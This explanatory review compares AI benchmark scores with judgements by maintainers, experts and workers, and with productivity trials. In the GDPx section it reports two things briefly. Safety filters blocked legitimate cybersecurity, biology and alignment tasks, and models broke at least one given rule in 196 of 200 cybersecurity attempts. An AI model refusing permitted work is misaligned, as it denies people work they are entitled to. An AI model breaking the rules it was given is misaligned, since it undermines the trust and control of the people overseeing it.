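In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified judged AI-written patches. Two came from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, which are three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5), covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

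METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They may have guessed in some cases, since AI-written code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember an old patch.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub as they normally would, with two exceptions. They did not have the automatic checks that usually run on a new patch, though they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. They also had to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any. The second exception helped the models, since missing tests had been the most common fault in the passing solutions of the August study.

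For the main comparison, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automatic grader. To check this, it had maintainers look at 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found valid work for only one issue. But the sample wasn't random, and the overly narrow tests that OpenAI found in its audit suggest that the assumption is less safe for the issues models fail most often. If maintainers would have accepted more of the failing patches, the true gap is smaller than the study's figure.

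### Correcting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their projects had merged all of them. They weren't far from accepting the rest. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections probably turned on details about which maintainers can disagree. Reviewers this strict will also turn down some good AI-written patches, and it would be unfair to count all of those rejections against the models. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

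normalised score = share of patches accepted / 0.68

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model's normalised score is 50%. The correction doesn't change the automatic grader's scores, because all the human patches pass the tests.

Before correcting for the maintainers' strictness, the automatic grader's scores were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates. After the correction, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. These gaps imply that the models' patches passed the tests about 58% of the time and that maintainers accepted about 23% of all patches, or 33% after the correction. So maintainers accepted about four in ten of the patches that passed the tests, or nearly six in ten after the correction.

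The correction rests on just 47 patches, so the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from roughly 55% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's standard error leaves out this uncertainty. If maintainers accepted some of the old patches because they recognised them, the measured rate of 68% is too high and the gap is smaller than it looks.

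METR tested whether the gap came from reviewers rejecting patches over minor flaws. It counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The models' scores were still only about half of what the automatic grader gave them. The gap also appeared in all three projects, at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether the project or the reviewer has unusually high standards.

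### Why maintainers said no

For each rejection, the maintainers recorded whether the patch failed to fix the problem, broke other code or was badly written. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its test-passing patches failed to fix the issue. The maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 had still improved, because on many issues where the older model had failed the tests, it wrote a working patch whose only fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

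The same pattern appears when METR converts the results into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The overstatement varies by model. The tests overstate the horizon about twentyfold for GPT-5, sevenfold for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only twofold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The individual values are uncertain because SWE-bench issues don't vary much in length, so the fitted curve has to extend beyond the data.

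METR's figures also imply that the models' pass rates on the tests rose by about 28 points a year, while normalised acceptance rose by about 18. The difference is 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Without GPT-5, the only one of the five models that was not state of the art when it came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero or negative. In scikit-learn, acceptance improved faster than test results.

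METR notes that the agents had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally read the reviewer's comments and revise the patch. It thinks better prompting and elicitation could resolve many of the complaints, and it doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. The 24 points come from first drafts by agents in one basic scaffold, so they may be a poor guide to what a developer gets after ten minutes of back and forth with the same model.

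### Have newer models changed the picture?

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. According to *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reinterprets METR's data, nobody has measured acceptance as carefully for later models. That still seems to be true.

The closest thing to a replication is the benchmark described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). More than 20 open-source maintainers built its 150 tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also listed what would make them merge or reject a solution. A solution that fails any criterion marked as a "blocker" scores zero. Tests and other automatic checks cover some of the criteria, including whether the patch changes files it should have left alone, and a language model judges style.

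One task is to write a single function that prints every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program's output is the same either way, so an ordinary test would pass. But if somebody later changes where the function sends its warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. This counts as a blocker under the criteria.

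When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, which implies roughly 87% on the easiest 50. Even within a single benchmark, it's therefore hard to give one figure for how often a maintainer would merge a 2026 model's work. Scores have also risen since. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists a best result of 54.6% on the 100 hardest tasks in October, for Claude Opus 5.5. The comparison with June is loose because version 1.1 has its own rules. For example, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives zero to runs that made unfair use of the internet, such as looking up the solution.

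FrontierCode suggests that leading models in mid-2026 still often fell short of maintainers' standards on hard tasks. It can't show whether METR's 24-point gap has shrunk, because no person judged the models' patches, its tasks differ from METR's, and Lu and colleagues don't report how many rejected patches would have passed ordinary tests. They work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent.

### Merge decisions in ordinary projects

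Open-source projects judge AI-written code as part of their normal work, without the artificial conditions of a study. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents and people submitted to five projects in the first half of 2025. The projects merged 41% of the 1,059 pull requests from agents and 80% of the 953 from people. Dividing the agents' rate by the people's, as METR did, gives 51%.

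This is not a like-for-like comparison, though. Once a reviewer had approved them, the projects merged 95% of agents' pull requests and 96% of people's. Without an approval, they merged 12% of agents' pull requests and 61% of people's, perhaps because some of the human contributors were maintainers who could merge their own changes. People also choose which tasks to give an agent, and these may be easier or harder than the ones they keep.

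Other projects accept far more of agents' work. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on a field study in which about 80% of agents' pull requests were merged, whether one person handled them or several. This doesn't contradict METR, whose maintainers were looking at unguided first attempts. In everyday use, a developer can pick a suitable task and correct the agent before deciding whether to merge, and on a small project the person who decides may well be the one who asked for the code.

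A merge rate also doesn't measure how much work the merge took. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human code. Human acceptance is closer to real use than an automatic score, but it's also noisy, because reviewers can be too lenient as well as too strict. *Merged, Not Measured* looked at 30 merged patches that were supposed to make software run faster. Only 18 met the study's standard for a real improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the old, slow code, so they were no evidence that the patch worked.

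### Research judged by the people who know the answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had people judge work much larger and more open-ended than a patch. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

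One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by adjusting the model's internal weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that analyses tables of data becomes less accurate because the data has changed. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the open-source scaffold OpenClaw, had six days for each question, with $3,000 of credit for its own use and further computing time for experiments.

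The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The research team only had to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and request a more readable draft. The agents did better at this than most collaborators had expected. Before the experiment, nine of 11 had predicted that the agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

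According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents mainly lacked judgement. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The alarm agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within the first 14 hours, often based on small or artificial datasets. It then used the remaining days to argue that no alarm of the desired kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their credit unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

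The agents also had AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper and a review form. In about fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. These results don't show that an AI reviewer could replace the human ones, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. The AI reviewer was also milder than the experts, mostly giving a "weak reject" to work they rejected outright.

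These verdicts call for caution because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Unlike METR's maintainers, they were given no human-written work for comparison, which would have shown how strict they were. That would have been useful because peer review is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Still, scores of 1 and 2 from confident reviewers are far from borderline. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected the study's design and the reading of the logs.

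A poor scaffold doesn't seem to explain the failures. The team repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw most of the same problems. This agent found a dataset with real changes, while the first agent had relied mainly on artificial ones. But it used up its credit in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and made no novel contribution.

Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and without an automatic score for the same papers, the gap can't be measured in points either. But the results contrast sharply with those on research tasks that a program can score. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts at such tasks, for example by training a small language model more efficiently. They don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies involves open-ended questions like the two they tested and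 how much involves improving a fixed measure. If most of it involves improving a fixed measure, agents could speed up AI development a great deal while still writing papers that experts reject.

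## What happens when the test tasks are made more like real jobs?

Besides replacing the automatic grader with a person, benchmark designers can change the tasks themselves. Since autumn 2025, several groups have built tests from professionals' real work. The best scores on these tests range from 12% to about 70%. The tests differ in too many ways besides realism for the lower scores on the more realistic ones to show the size of the gap.

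### From office documents to a simulated workplace

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues report in *GDPVAL* that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the benchmark's 1,320 tasks, based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 mainly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. The model gets everything it needs and has to return a finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet, that would take an expert seven hours on average.

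For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the model and a professional, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Arora (2025), in a review also titled *GDPVAL*, reports that this rate had reached 70.9% by the time of GPT-5.2 that December.

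These figures count ties in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If one comparison in ten ended in a tie, for example, it would win 45% and tie 10%, for a score of 55%. The comparisons also don't measure how bad the losing products were. A losing report may be slightly less polished, or it may contain an invented figure that would get its author fired. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71% of the time, and some could probably guess which product came from a model, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Some losses had trivial causes. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files more carefully, it stopped producing the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by five points.

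Expert grading is expensive, so later GDPval results often come from a cheaper version. Artificial Analysis reuses the 220 public tasks to compare models with one another, and converts the results into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. A lead of *d* points implies that the stronger model wins with probability

*P*(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by nearly 150 points, which gives a win rate of about 70%. That win rate is against another model, while GPT-5.2's similar score was against professionals, so the rating doesn't show whether either model would satisfy an employer.

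A month after GDPval, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that uses whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed it with the data company Scale AI. Its 240 projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Epoch AI, on its *Remote Labor Index* page, puts the work at more than 6,000 hours, or about 25 per project. An AI agent has to complete each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare its work with a paid professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

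At launch the best agent reached 2.5%, or six projects. Eight months later Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, about twice the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8. Even 16.1% is far below the scores on GDPval, although graders answer roughly the same question in both tests. Longer projects probably explain some of the difference. But the index also includes many jobs in 3D design, architecture, video and audio, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A model that writes excellent memos may be bad at animation, so the lower score may reflect a different kind of work as well as a more realistic test.

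Agents' Last Exam, released in June 2026 by a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, returns to automatic grading. Yiyou Sun, one of its main authors, said the team wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. thenote.app's *Surprise upset* reports that the tasks come from professionals' work histories and cover 55 fields. The agent works on a virtual computer, where it has to both type commands and click through ordinary programs. GPT-5.5 had the highest score at launch, 24.0%. OpenAI has since featured the exam in its announcement of GPT-5.6.

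The exam's working conditions are more like an office's than GDPval's are, since in GDPval the model mainly returns a document. But code grades more than 90% of the exam, so its judging is less like a client's or manager's than GDPval's is. Which test is more realistic depends on whether the reader cares more about how the agent works or about who has to be satisfied with the result.

### A benchmark designed to be hard

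In November 2026, Kan, Megalaa and Patel introduced *GDPx* as a replacement for GDPval, which they consider inadequate for today's agents. They also reject sampling occupations by their share of the economy. They think the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors where very capable models are most valuable, so they cover fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and law, and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance.

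The leaderboard on SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site lists 206 tasks in 11 domains, from 14 partner companies. Each agent works in a simulated workplace with a default limit of eight hours and gets three attempts, according to Under30CEO. The limit applies to the agent and isn't an estimate of how long a person would need. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%.

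That 12% is an average in which every domain counts equally, though some domains use all-or-nothing grades and others a sliding scale, as menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains. It is therefore not quite the share of tasks that the model completed. Opus 5.5 scored zero in both finance and law, so its average in the other nine domains must be about 14.7%. Safety filters also lower some scores, because they can block work on tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. When SemiAnalysis leaves out those three domains, Astra moves into first place, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. A refusal is a real failure for a company that wants legitimate biology done, but it is poor evidence about what the model could do without the filter.

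GDPx records whether models follow the rules they are given, which most benchmarks don't measure. Tamindir reports that models broke at least one rule in 196 of the 200 cybersecurity attempts in GDPx's alignment tests. An employer might not accept work done that way, even if the agent finished the task.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject. It is a research and consulting firm whose clients include investors and technology companies, according to Improve the News Foundation, and part of its GDPx article is for paying subscribers. Its partners have a more direct interest, since Tamindir describes them as start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. Low scores in their specialities suggest that developers need more of that data, which gives the partners a reason to prefer tasks that models fail. The tasks could still be fair, and writing them probably required specialist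 knowledge, but outsiders have had little time to check them for the kinds of defects that OpenAI found in the SWE-bench tests.

### The same kind of work with less help

Several of these tests include finance tasks, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what happens when models get less help. GDPval includes finance among its sectors and supplies the full context of each task. The deals in *DeepFinance* (Hahn et al., 2026), a benchmark for private equity and investment banking, require more judgement about which information to trust. Its 21 tasks take a professional an average of 27.1 hours each. Each task comes with an average of 19 files, and graders use about 84 criteria written by experts. In GDPx, the model works on a mock deal in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and it must find the facts it needs in roughly 2,000 files.

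| Benchmark | Files supplied | What earns credit | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, all sectors | Up to 17 in the public tasks | A product at least as good as a professional's | 70.9% |
| DeepFinance | 19 on average | Each criterion met | 57.6% |
| GDPx, finance | About 2,000 | Not the same in every domain | Zero for every model but one |

The last two rows are easier to compare because GPT-6 Astra took both tests. It had the best result in DeepFinance, meeting 57.6% of the criteria, and scored zero in GDPx finance. The two sets of results came out within a week of each other. Since the model was the same, the drop must come from the tests. But the tests differ in both the number of files and the scoring, and no one has published one version of the deal with 19 files and another with 2,000, which would separate the two effects.

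There is better evidence that missing context by itself lowers performance. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models a version of GDPval with less context in the prompts, the models did worse. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes a pattern in the original results that is consistent with this. Models did well when a brief laid out everything they needed, and appeared to do worse in occupations that depend on inferring what is left unsaid or building connections over time.

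The effect of ending partial credit is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a task has 84 criteria and a model meets each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all of them is

*P*(all met) = *p*⁸⁴

If a model has a 99% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it completes 43% of tasks without a fault. At 95% it completes only about 1%, although its partial-credit score would still be 95%. The true share of perfect tasks should be higher, because real criteria aren't independent and one misunderstanding can make a model fail a dozen of them at once. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, shows the same effect in general office work with thousands of emails, chat messages and transcripts. Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them in only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark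 exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

Both ways of scoring have drawbacks. A fund manager might happily accept an analysis that misses two minor points out of 84. But Hahn and colleagues found that leading models often calculate correctly from the wrong inputs, or find evidence that should change the decision and then don't act on it. Partial credit rewards the correct calculation even though the fund manager is left with a wrong valuation. The most useful score would weight each criterion by the consequences of getting it wrong. FrontierCode does something somewhat similar when it fails a patch for a single serious fault.

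### Why a very hard test can mislead too

A benchmark score depends on which tasks the designers picked. People often treat a low score on a difficult benchmark as more accurate than a high score on an easier one, but either can be misleading. For example, an analyst might do 100 different tasks in a month, and a model might do the 60 easiest well enough to use. A benchmark made from the 20 easiest would give the model 100%, and one made from the 20 hardest would give it zero. Both would use real tasks, but the first would overstate the model's usefulness by 40 points and the second would understate it by 60.

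GDPx is closer to the second case. Kan and colleagues discuss the expertise needed to write tasks that current models solve less than 20% of the time, so a top score of 12% partly reflects their success in writing hard tasks. Such tasks are useful for telling the best models apart for as long as possible, but an accountant can learn very little from the score about how much of next week's work a model could do. Within FrontierCode, too, one model's score depended heavily on how many of the easier tasks were counted.

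More realistic tasks are therefore not enough to estimate what share of a job a model can do. Researchers also need to sample tasks roughly in proportion to how often they come up, and weight them by time or importance. GDPval took some steps toward this by choosing occupations based on total wages and mapping tasks to an official list of work activities. But it has only 30 tasks per occupation, and it leaves out work that depends on private software, tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words) or talking to people.

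### What workers thought of the output

The broadest attempt so far is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the FutureTech group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The project draws on more than 10,000 task entries from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation, and over 40 models. The preliminary results cover more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 evaluations. GPT-4 screened the entries for tasks where a language model could save at least 10% of the time. The researchers then wrote two concrete examples of each task and had five models attempt each example.

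People with experience of the job rated each answer from 1 to 9, based on how they thought a manager would see it. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 meant it was of average quality, and a 9 meant it was superior. Across all the models, about 60% of answers scored at least 7. The rate ranged from 47% in law to 73% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only the parts of the job that involve text.

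Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve of the same form as METR's, with the time *t* that a person needs in minutes:

*P*(rating of 7 or more) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.09 − 0.31 log₁₀ *t*)))

For a 100-minute task, the formula gives a success rate of 62%. The curves for higher standards give about 50% for at least average quality and 27% for superior quality. Changing what counts as success moves the result by more than 30 points, even with the same tasks, models and judges.

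The curve is also much flatter than METR's. Success falls from 69% for ten-minute tasks to 53% for tasks that take 24 hours of work, while METR's curve for a model with a two-hour horizon drops from 90% to 10% over the same range. If Mertens and colleagues are right, models don't abruptly start failing at some task length, and automation should spread gradually across many kinds of work instead of arriving suddenly in one kind after another. They estimate that success on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to 65% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, most of the text-based tasks they studied would reach 80% to 95% success by 2029 at the minimally sufficient standard, which they describe as a particularly fast scenario.

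Real work may be less forgiving than these ratings imply. The pool included very small and old models, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, so an average of 60% suggests that the standard was lenient. The evaluators also did not have to send the answers to a client or live with the consequences. Describing a task in text may remove much of what makes it long. If a report takes a week because the author has to chase five colleagues for figures, a prompt that already contains the figures describes a shorter task. The task times were also the evaluators' own estimates, and errors in them would flatten the curve even if the true decline were steep.

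Still, unlike the harder benchmarks, the study covers ordinary tasks that nobody selected because models fail them. It finds that models do a passable job on more than half of these tasks, much more than the GDPx result alone would suggest.

### One researcher tries to automate his own job

Anson Ho of Epoch AI was the researcher who had models write a newsletter and copy an article into Substack, two of three tasks he chose from his own work in early 2026. He thought GDPval had fallen short as an early warning of automation, because models had matched experts on it while AI's economic effects remained modest. So he gave agents tasks he actually had to do, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and considered whether he would use the results.

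The third task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model of AI automation with more than forty adjustable parameters. Claude Code had access to the research paper and the original website. It quickly produced a working site, but many of the site's predictions differed greatly from the original's, and it lacked features such as a mode for comparing scenarios. Ho considered the site unusable, though it might well have passed a quick visual check.

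AI did worst at copying the article, which takes Ho about two hours of dull work. He first tried Claude's browser extension, which couldn't copy the whole text at once and ended up scrolling down the page and reading it screenshot by screenshot, and then turned to ChatGPT Atlas. These results would have been hard to predict from how long each task takes a person or how intellectually difficult it is. Ho also found writing an article easier than building the website, but expected AI to master building the website first.

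He gave the agents a 10% chance of completing the website task by the end of 2026, 5% for the article and 10% for the publishing, for an expected total of 0.25 tasks completed. He thought they would reach a 50% chance on each task between late 2027 and early 2029. He didn't expect to lose his job then, because he would probably move on to whatever the agents still couldn't do. For instance, if a model came up with better questions for Epoch AI's podcast, someone would still have to ask good follow-ups during the conversation.

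Three tasks and one judge can't give a general success rate. Ho also picked tasks that he expected to be relatively hard for AI, so his trial is biased in the same direction as GDPx, and more skilled users might have got better results from the same agents. The trial does add a detailed record of what went wrong in work whose standard he knew well. Much stronger models have come out since, so the results are dated, but the trial takes an afternoon and anyone can repeat it with their own work. If a few hundred people in different occupations did so, with tasks picked at random from their calendars, the evidence would be much better.

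### Mathematics, where research can check the exam

Mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems, so AI can be tested on real research questions as well as on benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems (97.6%) in the corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. When Epoch AI tested AI on 68 open problems with a fixed budget, the AI solved two, or about 3%.

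The difference of almost 95 points between the two results doesn't measure the benchmark gap in mathematics. At least one person has solved each Tier 4 problem, while no one had solved the open problems when they went on the list. A human mathematician with the same budget would probably have solved none of them. The comparison shows that a model with near-perfect exam results can't necessarily answer research questions on demand, but can sometimes answer one that people hadn't. Some of the other 66 might also be solvable with more computing time or more attempts than the fixed budget allowed.

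Even the open problems leave out part of a mathematician's job. Someone has already decided that the question is interesting and stated it precisely, whereas mathematicians spend much of their time looking for a question worth asking, or for a weaker version of it that they can prove. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had trouble with this sort of judgement. To measure the gap, researchers would need problems as hard as the ones mathematicians meet in an ordinary month. Most of those are neither exam questions with a known answer nor problems that everyone else has failed to solve.

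## What happens when people work with the models?

A model that does a task well by itself can still be of little help to a person doing the same task. Someone using a chatbot has to work out what to ask, include the facts that a benchmark would supply, notice mistakes in the reply and act on the parts that are correct.

Any of these steps can fail. Suppose users mention all the necessary facts 70% of the time, the model answers correctly 90% of the time when they do, and users follow 70% of the correct answers. They would reach the right result in about 44% of cases, although the model would score 90% on a benchmark that supplied the facts. If the same people would have done so 45% of the time with a search engine, the model has not improved their results.

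### Medical advice for the public

Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmark papers, and another group of colleagues describe a University of Oxford trial in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to say which condition might be causing the symptoms and what to do about it, with options ranging from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home.

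When the models worked alone with the full description, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better on either measure than the people without a model.

Knowledge was lost at several points in the conversations. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message left out some relevant information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, so about half of the remaining loss came afterwards, when participants left the right suggestion out of their answer. The models also contributed, giving opposite advice to two people who described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words.

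The participants weren't actually ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or ask more questions. The models are also old by now, and a newer one might do more to draw out missing details. But the trial shows that a high score on medical questions doesn't guarantee any benefit to patients. It also casts doubt on testing for that benefit with simulated users, a cheaper method that Mondal and Bhardwaj propose as one tool for measuring utility. When the Oxford researchers had language models play the patients, the results did not predict how real people would fare.

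### Developers who were slower and felt faster

Experts might avoid these problems, since they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. METR's first trial with software developers tested people who knew their projects very well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 16 participants had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards.

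The developers listed 246 real tasks that they already wanted to do and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, developers using AI couldn't look more productive by splitting one job into three. When AI was allowed, developers could choose whether to use it, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they reported how long each task took, including any changes that reviewers requested.

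The trial measured the relative change in average time:

*S* = (time with AI allowed / time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative value means that AI saved time. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so the developers were slower with AI. (The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the analysis corrects for this using the developers' own estimates.)

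Nobody had predicted a slowdown of this kind. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the forecasts and the outcome work out as follows:

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts | about 37 minutes |
| Forecast by the developers beforehand | 46 minutes |
| The developers' belief afterwards | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 71 minutes |

The developers' time estimates for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged how AI affected those times, and weeks of practice barely changed their minds.

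To see where the time went, the researchers labelled 84 usable hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also complained that the AI lacked the knowledge of the project's unwritten conventions that they had built up over the years.

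Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: overoptimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable output, and the models' lack of the developers' unwritten knowledge. The slowdown was greater on tasks that the developers knew more about. That makes sense, because developers who already know which line to change gain little from a model that has to search for it, and they still have to check its code.

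Lack of skill with the tools is a less convincing explanation. More than half the developers had never used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much. The researchers are less sure whether some developers accepted slower work because it was easier. If working with AI takes less effort, it may well feel faster than it is.

Sixteen developers on mature projects can't represent the whole profession, and Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The trial is also consistent with METR's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often implement the main function of such tasks on its own, since the developer still had to do the rest.

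### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include no effect.

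METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided any task he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

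Such choices can have a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. AI saves 31% across all ten, but if the developer withholds the three tasks where it helps most, the trial will show a saving of 10%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks and people that enter the trial.

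METR also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. The measurements also had problems. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Others abandoned tasks when they were assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way.

The first trial may have had a milder version of the same bias. One developer who took part wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he left out tasks too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large open-ended ones where he thought AI might have helped more. This could have exaggerated the slowdown, but we don't know how many other developers did the same.

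An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speedup of about 20%, compared with about 6% in METR's data overall. But the analyst deliberately chose values that favour high speedups, to see how much selection might matter, and did not offer 20% as a best guess.

METR has listed several ways to redesign the study, all with drawbacks. More people might accept a few days without AI if the trials were shorter and better paid. Setting everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but the trial would lose the realism that made the first one unusual. Researchers could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would reduce selection among tasks, but even fewer enthusiasts would agree to take part,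 and the estimate would be less precise.

### Speed and value

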